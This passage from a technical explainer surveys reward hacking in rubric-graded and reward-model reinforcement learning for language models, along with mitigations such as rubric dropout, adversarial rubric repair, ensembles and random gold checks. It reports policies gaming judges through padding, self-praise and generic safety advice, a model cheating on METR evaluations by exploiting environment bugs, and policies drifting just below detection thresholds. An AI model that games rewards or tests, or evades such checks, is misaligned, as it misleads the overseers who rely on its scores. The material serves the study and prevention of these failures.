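where every weight counts as a positive number, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the question of how to treat a minor burn at home. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B covers more but also recommends putting butter on the burn.

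| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names two signs that call for a doctor | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains why ice is a bad idea | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about pain relief | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives harmful advice | −6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | | 15 | 14 |

Answer A scores 0.75 and answer B scores 0.70, so training favours A. If the judge overlooks the butter in B, B scores 1.00. If the rubric's author forgot the last criterion, the maximum falls to 14 points, and B again scores 1.00 while A scores 0.64. A better judge would notice the butter but would still be scoring against the incomplete rubric.

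HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead subtracts penalties and divides by the sum of the positive weights. A then scores 9/14 and B scores 8/14. This only rescales the rewards for a given prompt. GRPO standardises rewards within each group of answers, so it would train the policy in the same way.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues isolated judge errors by changing only the judge and keeping the policy, prompts and rubrics the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Their gold measure was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not use in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong and more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with it on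 92% of criteria in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge marked as met at that checkpoint but not at the previous one. They calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak judge, first → last checkpoint | Strong judge, range over training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

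The strong judge's rate did not trend upward. With the weak judge, the rate for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters rose as it had for the smaller one, starting near 39% in medicine and increasing by about 25 percentage points.

The answers also got worse on other measures, so the rising rate doesn't simply mean that the policy had run out of real improvements and judge errors made up more of the few new credits. Under the weak judge, the panel's average score for medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. The HealthBench score, which neither the training judge nor the panel computed, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

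The figure of 15% to 21% may understate how good the strong judge is. That judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did. Each scored around 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. Some of the panel's rejections could therefore be mistakes. The weak judge scored only 4 to 6 points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, yet the policies trained with the two judges differed greatly in what they learned. However, the experts marked answers from GPT-4 models, and the judges may do worse on answers from a policy trained to satisfy them.

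### Six recurring judge errors

GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into six types. The examples below are invented and again concern burns.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of several required parts is present | 33% | Says to cool the burn and remove jewellery | Only the cooling |
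| The answer matches the topic but not the claim | 21% | Says burns larger than the person's hand need medical care | "Serious burns need care" |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 18% | Says not to burst blisters | "Be gentle with the skin" |
| The reason or qualification is missing | 17% | Explains why ice is a bad idea | "Don't use ice" |
| A related idea replaces the required one | 8% | Recommends running water | A cold compress |
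| The list is too short | 3% | Names three warning signs | Two signs |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Better instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already told the judge to reject a criterion with several parts if any part was missing, yet accepting such criteria was still the most common error. Splitting them into separate items seems more promising, because the judge would check only one thing at a time.

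*MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related error, "vacuous credit", in which the judge gives a high mark for empty reassurance or generic safety advice when the required content is missing. A developer can check for it by deleting the passage that supposedly meets a criterion and having the judge mark the answer again. *MetaRubric* found that the judge still gave some of the marks after the deletion. Removing an undeserved mark could change the sign of an answer's advantage in GRPO, so that training discouraged an answer it would otherwise have reinforced.

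Judges can also favour features that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus, which let them estimate when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

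Exploitation appeared in six of the eight settings in which Qwen3-4B was trained, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started earlier for features that successful answers already tended to have during the first 60 steps, presumably because ordinary training reinforced those features along with the good answers. Self-praise, which was associated with unsuccessful answers, took longest to appear, and a pilot run of a few hundred steps would have missed it. It also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

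Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether the start of exploitation can be found from training logs alone. They gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and visible scores, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors that read each step on its own missed three of the six. Comparing early answers with late ones seems to matter, because a habit that looks harmless in one answer is suspicious when it spreads to all of them.

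### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, the developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and draws ten answers to each test prompt. The policy then computes the probability of these answers twice, with the rubric and without it:

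gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)] / (tokens in y)

Suppose the tokens in these answers have an average log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is then −0.3. On average, it can't be above zero. As it approaches zero, the policy is becoming more likely to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it does with it.

The gap is useful because answers written with the rubric in view were good throughout. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38. In both weak-judge runs, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened. The policy had probably started to write things that raised the judge's scores but that it would not write when trying to meet the rubric's criteria.

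Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it never gave a reason to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's score was highest. The method worked in these runs, but it saved only a modest amount of quality.

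### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The strong judge prevented much of the damage, but the model trained with it still did worse than the original model when judged without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three panel models to compare the two models' answers to 500 medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not.

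The rubric-free judges also rated both models on six scales from 1 to 7.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Neither HealthBench nor the stopping signal gave any warning. HealthBench is also a rubric, and its score rose for most of this run. The gap used as the stopping signal also kept narrowing, because it measures progress towards answers that meet the rubric, regardless of what the rubric omits.

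The rubric-free comparison was not neutral, because its judges had to score conciseness separately, pay special attention to factual errors, and score an answer that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises almost exactly the trained model's weakness. Judges with different instructions might have preferred the original less often, and no people took part in the comparison. Still, a drop of almost a full point in factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, and average answer length had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

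The researchers suspect that the rubrics rewarded adding things and seldom penalised errors. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. The last two columns show the weighted share of criteria that the answers satisfied.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement of fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
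| A list, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or good organisation | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety advice, such as seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows, which reward including something, carry 90.2% of the weight. The last two carry 8.6%, and the remainder fits neither group. Authors can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. Safety advice showed the largest rise, perhaps because a policy can add a standard sentence about consulting a doctor to almost any medical answer.

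*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes the decline to this imbalance, but the evidence shows only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt's answers at eight checkpoints. Answers that met more of the criteria that reward inclusion tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But all three increased during training, so they would correlate even if something else caused the increases.

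The share of false claims had almost no correlation with these criteria (−0.01). Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. To show that the imbalance caused the decline, researchers would have to train the same policy with the same judge on rubrics that differ only in the weight they give to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run that experiment, and they trained each configuration only once.

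### Criteria for what must be absent

The obvious remedy is to penalise errors, padding and irrelevant material. He and colleagues (2025) did something similar by adding a fixed set of criteria for known failures to every rubric. Someone has to anticipate these failures and write the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing targeted penalties but report no results for them.

A penalty also has to be large enough. If extra material earns g points and has a probability p of triggering a penalty of w points, adding it pays on average whenever

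g > p · w

In the burn rubric, answer B's additional content earns 5 points and harmful advice loses 6. Adding that content therefore raises the expected score unless the chance of including harmful advice is above 83%. To cancel that gain when the risk is 20%, the penalty would have to be at least 25 points. Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers involve the same trade-off. Real rubrics that give 3.6% of their weight to avoiding false statements are unlikely to deter much guessing.

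Another approach stops good marks on some criteria from compensating for bad marks on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups checklist items into dimensions, and an answer earns credit for a dimension only if it meets every item in it. In the burn example, a "safe treatment" dimension could require both running water and no harmful advice. Answer B would then lose all credit for that dimension, however many other criteria it met. However, a nearly correct answer may earn no more than a bad one, which gives the policy less information about how to improve.

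### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn a habit that satisfies the same criterion on every prompt, such as opening with a tidy list because many rubrics ask for good organisation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reduce the benefit of such habits by leaving randomly chosen criteria out of the reward at each step. They keep at least three criteria and score all answers to the same prompt on the same ones, so that the answers are compared fairly.

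On average, this changes only the scale of the differences between answers, which GRPO's standardisation removes. The effect comes from the added noise. If an answer's lead over the group is a sum of contributions from separate criteria, and each criterion is dropped with probability f, the variance of that lead is

f(1 − f) · (sum of the squared contributions)

With f = 0.5, a 6-point lead from one criterion has a standard deviation of 3, while the same lead from six 1-point criteria has a standard deviation of only about 1.2. Training therefore gets a clearer signal from answers that are better in many respects than from those that exploit one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

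They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, as the gold measure. None of the test questions or rubric criteria appeared in training, although the science test questions came from a collection that also supplied training questions. The table shows the average gold score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Subject and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
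|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the score of the largest medical policy to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group produced an even lower score, 27.0. This weighting may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to game.

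The medical gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers repeated only one of these settings, the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1, compared with 26.2 in the first, which put it slightly below the run without dropout. The science results are more convincing, at least for the 8B policy.

Even there, dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were much closer, at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with it. A developer who can measure the gold score would gain far more by stopping at the peak than by using dropout and training past it, so dropout is most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

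Many rubrics state the same requirement twice, which weakens the method. If two criteria are duplicates and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together as a group, and they report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is measured against the disappointing repeat run, and the grouped version did slightly worse than the first run.

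### Repairing a rubric with adversarial answers

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Another rubric requires a definition of convergence but does not say what a correct definition contains, so the judge accepts a wrong one.

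Their method alternates between attack and repair:

1. A language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the answer fails at least one criterion.
4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and preserves the other valid criteria.

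The process runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three rounds without an accepted revision. Each criterion must check a single requirement, contain the facts needed to judge it, and not overlap with the others. These rules should also reduce judge errors caused by vague or multi-part criteria.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Both halves of the attack contributed to the improvement. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the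 improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

The researchers also trained three small models on 2,000 prompts and measured each in five ways. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 15.6% before training to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative. These results suggest that the repaired rubrics are better, but they are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers did not track how the rubric reward and a gold measure diverged during training.

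The policy may also find a weakness that the attacker never tried, especially late in training, when its answers have changed most. *MetaRubric* instead uses the policy's answers to adapt the rubric during training. This addresses weaknesses as they appear, but it makes rewards from different stages of a run hard to compare, so the developer also needs a fixed gold measure. Both methods depend on models to recognise defects, and a model's error can cause the rubric to penalise good answers.

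### What automatic tests can and cannot check

For code and mathematics, developers can often replace the judge with an exact check, such as running a program against a set of tests. A test gives no credit for confident wording, neat formatting or length, so it removes the judge's biases. Tests have an omission problem too, because a limited set, such as the two tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, covers only some of what a program should do. A capable model may also find a way to pass without solving the task.

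This can make it hard to say how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same software set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

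| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do, and the result is far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

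The same choice arises when tests supply the training reward. Giving no reward for detected cheating is clearly better than rewarding it, but undetected cheating still earns as much reward as before, so training can favour whatever the detector misses. If a later model is caught cheating less often, it may be more honest or harder to catch. METR raises this concern about undesirable behaviour in general, and says that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle it without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

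## Making the reward harder to exploit

Most open-ended requests have no automatic test, so developers also try to make the learned reward harder to exploit. More preference data is usually the first thing to try, because it needs no change to the training method. Reshaping the scores takes almost no extra compute, but an ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Refreshing the reward model or checking it during training requires good judgements of the policy's new answers.

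### More preference data

Wang, Du and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers and used each model to pick the best of 64 sampled answers. The average capture index, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in the gold reward, was 0.42, 0.25 and 0.17 respectively. The first 15,000 extra pairs lowered the index by 0.17 and the next 60,000 lowered it by 0.08, so the reduction per pair was about eight times as large in the first batch.

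The base model also matters. With 20,000 training pairs each, the Qwen proxy ordered 86.6% of held-out pairs correctly and the Llama proxy 79.7%, so a developer who is short of labels should try a stronger base model before buying more labels. Choosing a reward model from a different family than the policy made little difference, changing the capture index by at most 0.027.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of collecting more data. The gold reward supplied the labels, so more labels were bound to bring the proxy closer to it. But human labels contain shared preferences, such as a liking for confident answers, and the reward model would learn those preferences more precisely from a larger dataset. The comparison also used only best-of-n, so it does not show how much the extra data would help in reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from the initial model.

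### Bounding the score

A reward model's scores have no upper limit, so one badly overrated answer can have a large effect on training. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the raw score with a comparison against a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−[score of the answer − score of the reference answer]))

This S-shaped function, called a sigmoid, is also the Bradley-Terry formula, so the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer over the reference answer. With several reference answers, the method averages these probabilities.

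| Lead over the reference | Reward | Gain from one more point of lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.00003 |

Suppose a good answer scores 5 points above the reference and a faulty one scores 10 above it. Raw scores with λ = 1 multiply the odds of the faulty answer over the good one by exp(5), or about 148, in the exact solution of the training objective. The sigmoid with λ = 0.25 responds to small leads as strongly as raw scores do, but it multiplies those odds by only 1.03, so the policy gains almost nothing by moving from a very high score to an extreme one.

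Applying a sigmoid to the reward can't correct a wrong ranking. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one, the padded answer still gets a higher reward, and best-of-n picks the same answer as before. Moderate biases also keep most of their effect, because the curve is steepest where the policy's answers score about the same as the reference, which is often where training starts.

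The reference should score close to the policy's answers. If it is much better or much worse, the sigmoid is nearly flat and real improvements barely raise the reward. The sigmoid also has less effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so magnifies small differences again. In a group of two answers, the advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the sigmoid.

Scoring the reference answers once per prompt takes little compute, so the method is worth trying whenever a few answers receive extreme scores. It is a poor choice for correcting a known bias such as length.

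### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine k scores r₁, …, rₖ:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ

uncertainty-penalised score = mean − w · (variance of the scores)

The weight w sets the penalty for disagreement. In this invented example, three reward models score three answers and w is 0.5.

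| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Fools one model | 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Fools all three | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one because one model gives the second answer far too high a score. The minimum and the penalised score both put the sound answer ahead. All three methods rank the last answer first because the scores don't reveal an error that every model shares.

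Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and measured quality with a much larger gold model. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, they found no over-optimisation when they selected responses by the ensemble's minimum or penalised score, but they did find it with the mean score when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over the average single model.

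In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only with a KL penalty. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it when the ensemble used the minimum or the penalised score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five models in the ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained language models from scratch with five different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles of separately pretrained models with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A larger model rated the summary selected by a single reward model above the original policy's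 on 85.3% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

Ensembles with separate pretraining also led to less over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, but their reward models still shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were in list format. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, whereas policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. Disagreement then stays low and gives little warning of the error.

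They also point out a problem with taking the minimum score across an ensemble. Only differences between a reward model's scores have meaning, so the models may have different zero points, and the minimum would then tend to come from whichever model had the lowest zero. They fixed this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. Even so, they found the minimum worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

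Reward models from different families may still share errors. Wang, Du and colleagues trained their Qwen policy against the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama proxy. The judges preferred the trained policy to the reference policy on 61.4% of prompts, compared with 66.6% when training used the Qwen proxy alone, and average length rose from 424 to 728 tokens. Both proxies gave higher scores to longer answers, so taking the lower score could not remove the incentive to write more.

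But the gold reward showed the opposite, rising from 1.67 to 1.78 standard deviations, while the capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.22. The ensemble result also comes from only two runs, whose win rates varied considerably. It is a good reason not to assume that the minimum is safe, but weak evidence that ensembles generally make answers worse.

An ensemble needs less computation if its members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one language model and reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. An overview in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two other designs that save computation. One gives each member its own small set of added weights, which worked better than separate heads in one comparison. The other averages the parameters of several models into one. However, Eisenstein and colleagues'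 results suggest that shared pretraining limits how much an ensemble can help. An ensemble is therefore most useful when labels are noisy and the developer already has several separately pretrained models.

Another option is to change the structure of a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) computes the score as a sum of non-negative factors and pushes most of them towards zero, so each score depends on only a few features. With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, held-out accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble and 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between score and length was 0.12 instead of 0.49.

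The evidence that this also produces better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues report that average benchmark accuracy rose from 55.7% to 62.3% for one of the two policies they trained. However, the eight scores they list for the untrained policy average 62.1%, which would make the gain only about 0.2 points.

### Refreshing the reward model on new answers

Ensembles and bounded scores leave the reward model unchanged while the policy moves away from the answers it was trained on. A developer can instead update it in rounds:

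1. Train the policy until the gold reward stops rising.
2. Draw new answers from the policy and collect fresh judgements of them.
3. Retrain the reward model with these judgements.
4. Resume training from the current policy, or start again from the original one.

In iterated RLHF, the new labels cover answers that the policy has learned to write, including those that exploit the old reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found, in simulations with a gold model, that over-optimisation shrank from round to round but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Starting again from the original policy was the most robust choice, presumably because it discards habits learned from earlier reward models. It also discards useful progress, and the paper found that it left less flexibility for optimisation.

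Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested which kind of update works. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. In each case, a weak judge built from the same model as the policy supplied the reward, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. They compared each method with training directly on the expert's scores and measured how much of that improvement it recovered.

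For the stories, training against the unchanged judge recovered 8%, even at the best checkpoint. Rewriting the judge's grading instructions recovered up to 35% with about 3,000 expert evaluations, a fiftieth as many as direct training used, but only the first rewrite helped much. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written critiques and scores recovered about 80% with up to 20 times fewer evaluations than direct training, and 100% with 3 times fewer. For Haiku, fine-tuning recovered 100% with a tenth of the evaluations, while rewriting the instructions recovered about 35%, slightly less than the 39% recovered with the unchanged judge.

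The written critiques seem to have mattered. When Ye and Benton trained a reward model only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of every update, even though they used as much data as in their largest critique-based run. A developer who pays experts to read answers should therefore record their reasons as well as their scores. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and human critiques may be less consistent than a model's.

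Over-optimisation was also difficult to reverse once it had occurred, so in the runs that changed only the judge's instructions, the expert scored about 100 answers every 50 steps. Collecting new judgements during training is worthwhile when a long run keeps producing new kinds of answers and the developer can get the judgements quickly enough to use them.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model during training without new labels. Their reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input, as well as its text. At every training step, they treat the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as a preferred and a rejected answer, and update a small part of the reward model on these pairs. The large language model inside the reward model stays fixed, so the additional computation is modest.

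With a Llama 3 policy, updating the reward model using the policy's activations raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. Similar updates without the activations reached 31.0%, and replacing the activations with random noise gave 25.4%, so the activations carried useful information. But the reward model generates its own training labels. If it overrates padding, it may label the padded answer as preferred and strengthen the error. Because the reward model reads the activations, the policy can also influence its score through them, not just through its text. The method may help a reward model adapt to new answers, but it cannot replace outside judgements of whether those answers are good.

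### Random gold checks during training

A developer can also use the gold reward on a small share of answers during training. Wang, Du and colleagues check each answer with probability p. Let U be its unconfirmed reward, the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The policy then receives

if unchecked: proxy reward

if checked: gold reward − F · max(0, U − τ)

F is the fine per unit of unconfirmed reward above a tolerance τ. They set τ so that 90% of the reference policy's answers fell below it. Averaging over the two cases gives

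average reward = gold reward + (1 − p) · U − p · F · max(0, U − τ)

Without checks, each unit of unconfirmed reward raises the policy's reward by one unit. If p · F = 1, the average reward for an answer above the tolerance is gold reward + τ − p · U, so further exploitation lowers it. With p · F = 0.1, further exploitation would still raise it. This fits the pilot runs, in which p · F values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 closed 17%, 20% and 44% of the gap in unconfirmed reward between training without checks and training entirely on the gold reward.

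The researchers kept p · F at 1 and compared frequent small fines with rare large ones. The table also includes checks without a fine, which only replace the proxy reward with the gold reward.

| Checks | Share of answers checked | Judges' win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Random, F = 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random, F = 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 0.21 |
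| Random, F = 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted, F = 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | −0.26 |

The win rate is the fairer measure because the checks make the gold reward part of the training reward. Across the three random conditions with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in p (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain came between p = 2% and p = 5%. Raising p from 5% to 20% added another half a percentage point and quadrupled the number of gold scores per run, from about 15,000 to 61,000.

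### Why large, rare fines work badly

If an answer has a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.5, its unconfirmed reward is 1.5, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.5 by 1.

| Check probability and fine | Reward if checked | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, F = 50 | −49.5 | 0.97 | 7.2 |
| 5%, F = 20 | −19.5 | 0.93 | 4.7 |
| 20%, F = 5 | −4.5 | 0.70 | 2.6 |

The averages are fairly close, but the rare fine makes the reward much noisier. The training algorithm in this experiment compares each answer's reward with the average for the other seven answers to the same prompt. If all eight answers are like this one and a check catches only one, the caught answer gets an advantage of −51.5, while each of the others gets about +7.4 for the same behaviour. These errors cancel over enough samples, but a single update can push the policy in the wrong direction. At a check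 rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no checked answer, compared with 17% at a rate of 20%.

The same problem appeared in the training logs, where the lowest advantage was −28.7 at a check rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without checks. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the difference in win rates to this noise. More frequent checks also bring more gold reward into training, but at a rate of 5%, checks added only 1.4 points without a fine, compared with 4.3 points with the fine.

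### Random or targeted checks

Wang, Du and colleagues targeted suspicious answers by checking any whose Qwen proxy score exceeded its Llama proxy score by more than a fixed threshold, set to select 5% of the reference policy's answers. This gave the highest win rate of any method that checked only some answers, but its lead over random checks with the same penalty was within the margin of error. The two proxies' scores diverged as the policy changed, which raised the share of checked answers to 8.2%. Per thousand checks, targeted and random checking improved the win rate by about the same amount.

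A policy can also learn to evade a fixed rule. Under targeted checks, 3.7% more answers fell just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% under random checks. The interval for this difference narrowly includes zero, so the result is only a first sign of evasion. Random checks are simpler, have a predictable cost and don't require a second reward model to score every answer. Similarly, when Ye and Benton chose examples for the expert to evaluate, picking the answers on which the judge and the expert disagreed most did not improve the judge more than picking at random.

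Random checks suit a developer who can use the gold judge on a few per cent of training answers but not on all of them. In this experiment the gold judge was a pair of reward models that could score answers immediately. Human raters would be far slower, and 15,000 human judgements might do more good as training data for the reward model. Wang, Du and colleagues did not compare these two uses of the same budget. A developer could do both by saving the checked answers and their gold scores for the next update of the reward model.

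## Limiting how hard the model is optimised

Better data, ensembles and gold checks reduce a reward model's errors, but some always remain, and the policy exploits them more the harder it is optimised. A developer can limit the optimisation by penalising the policy for moving away from the reference policy, stopping training early, or drawing fewer answers in best-of-n sampling.

The gold curve can guide all three choices:

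- **Early stopping.** The developer saves every checkpoint, smooths the gold curve and keeps the checkpoint at its highest point. The run should continue for a while past that point, in case gold reward has only paused.
- **KL penalty.** The developer trains with several coefficients, each about three times the last, and compares the highest gold reward that each run reaches.
- **Best-of-n.** The developer picks the smallest n whose gold reward is within the margin of error of the maximum.

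### Why a penalty means nothing without the reward's scale

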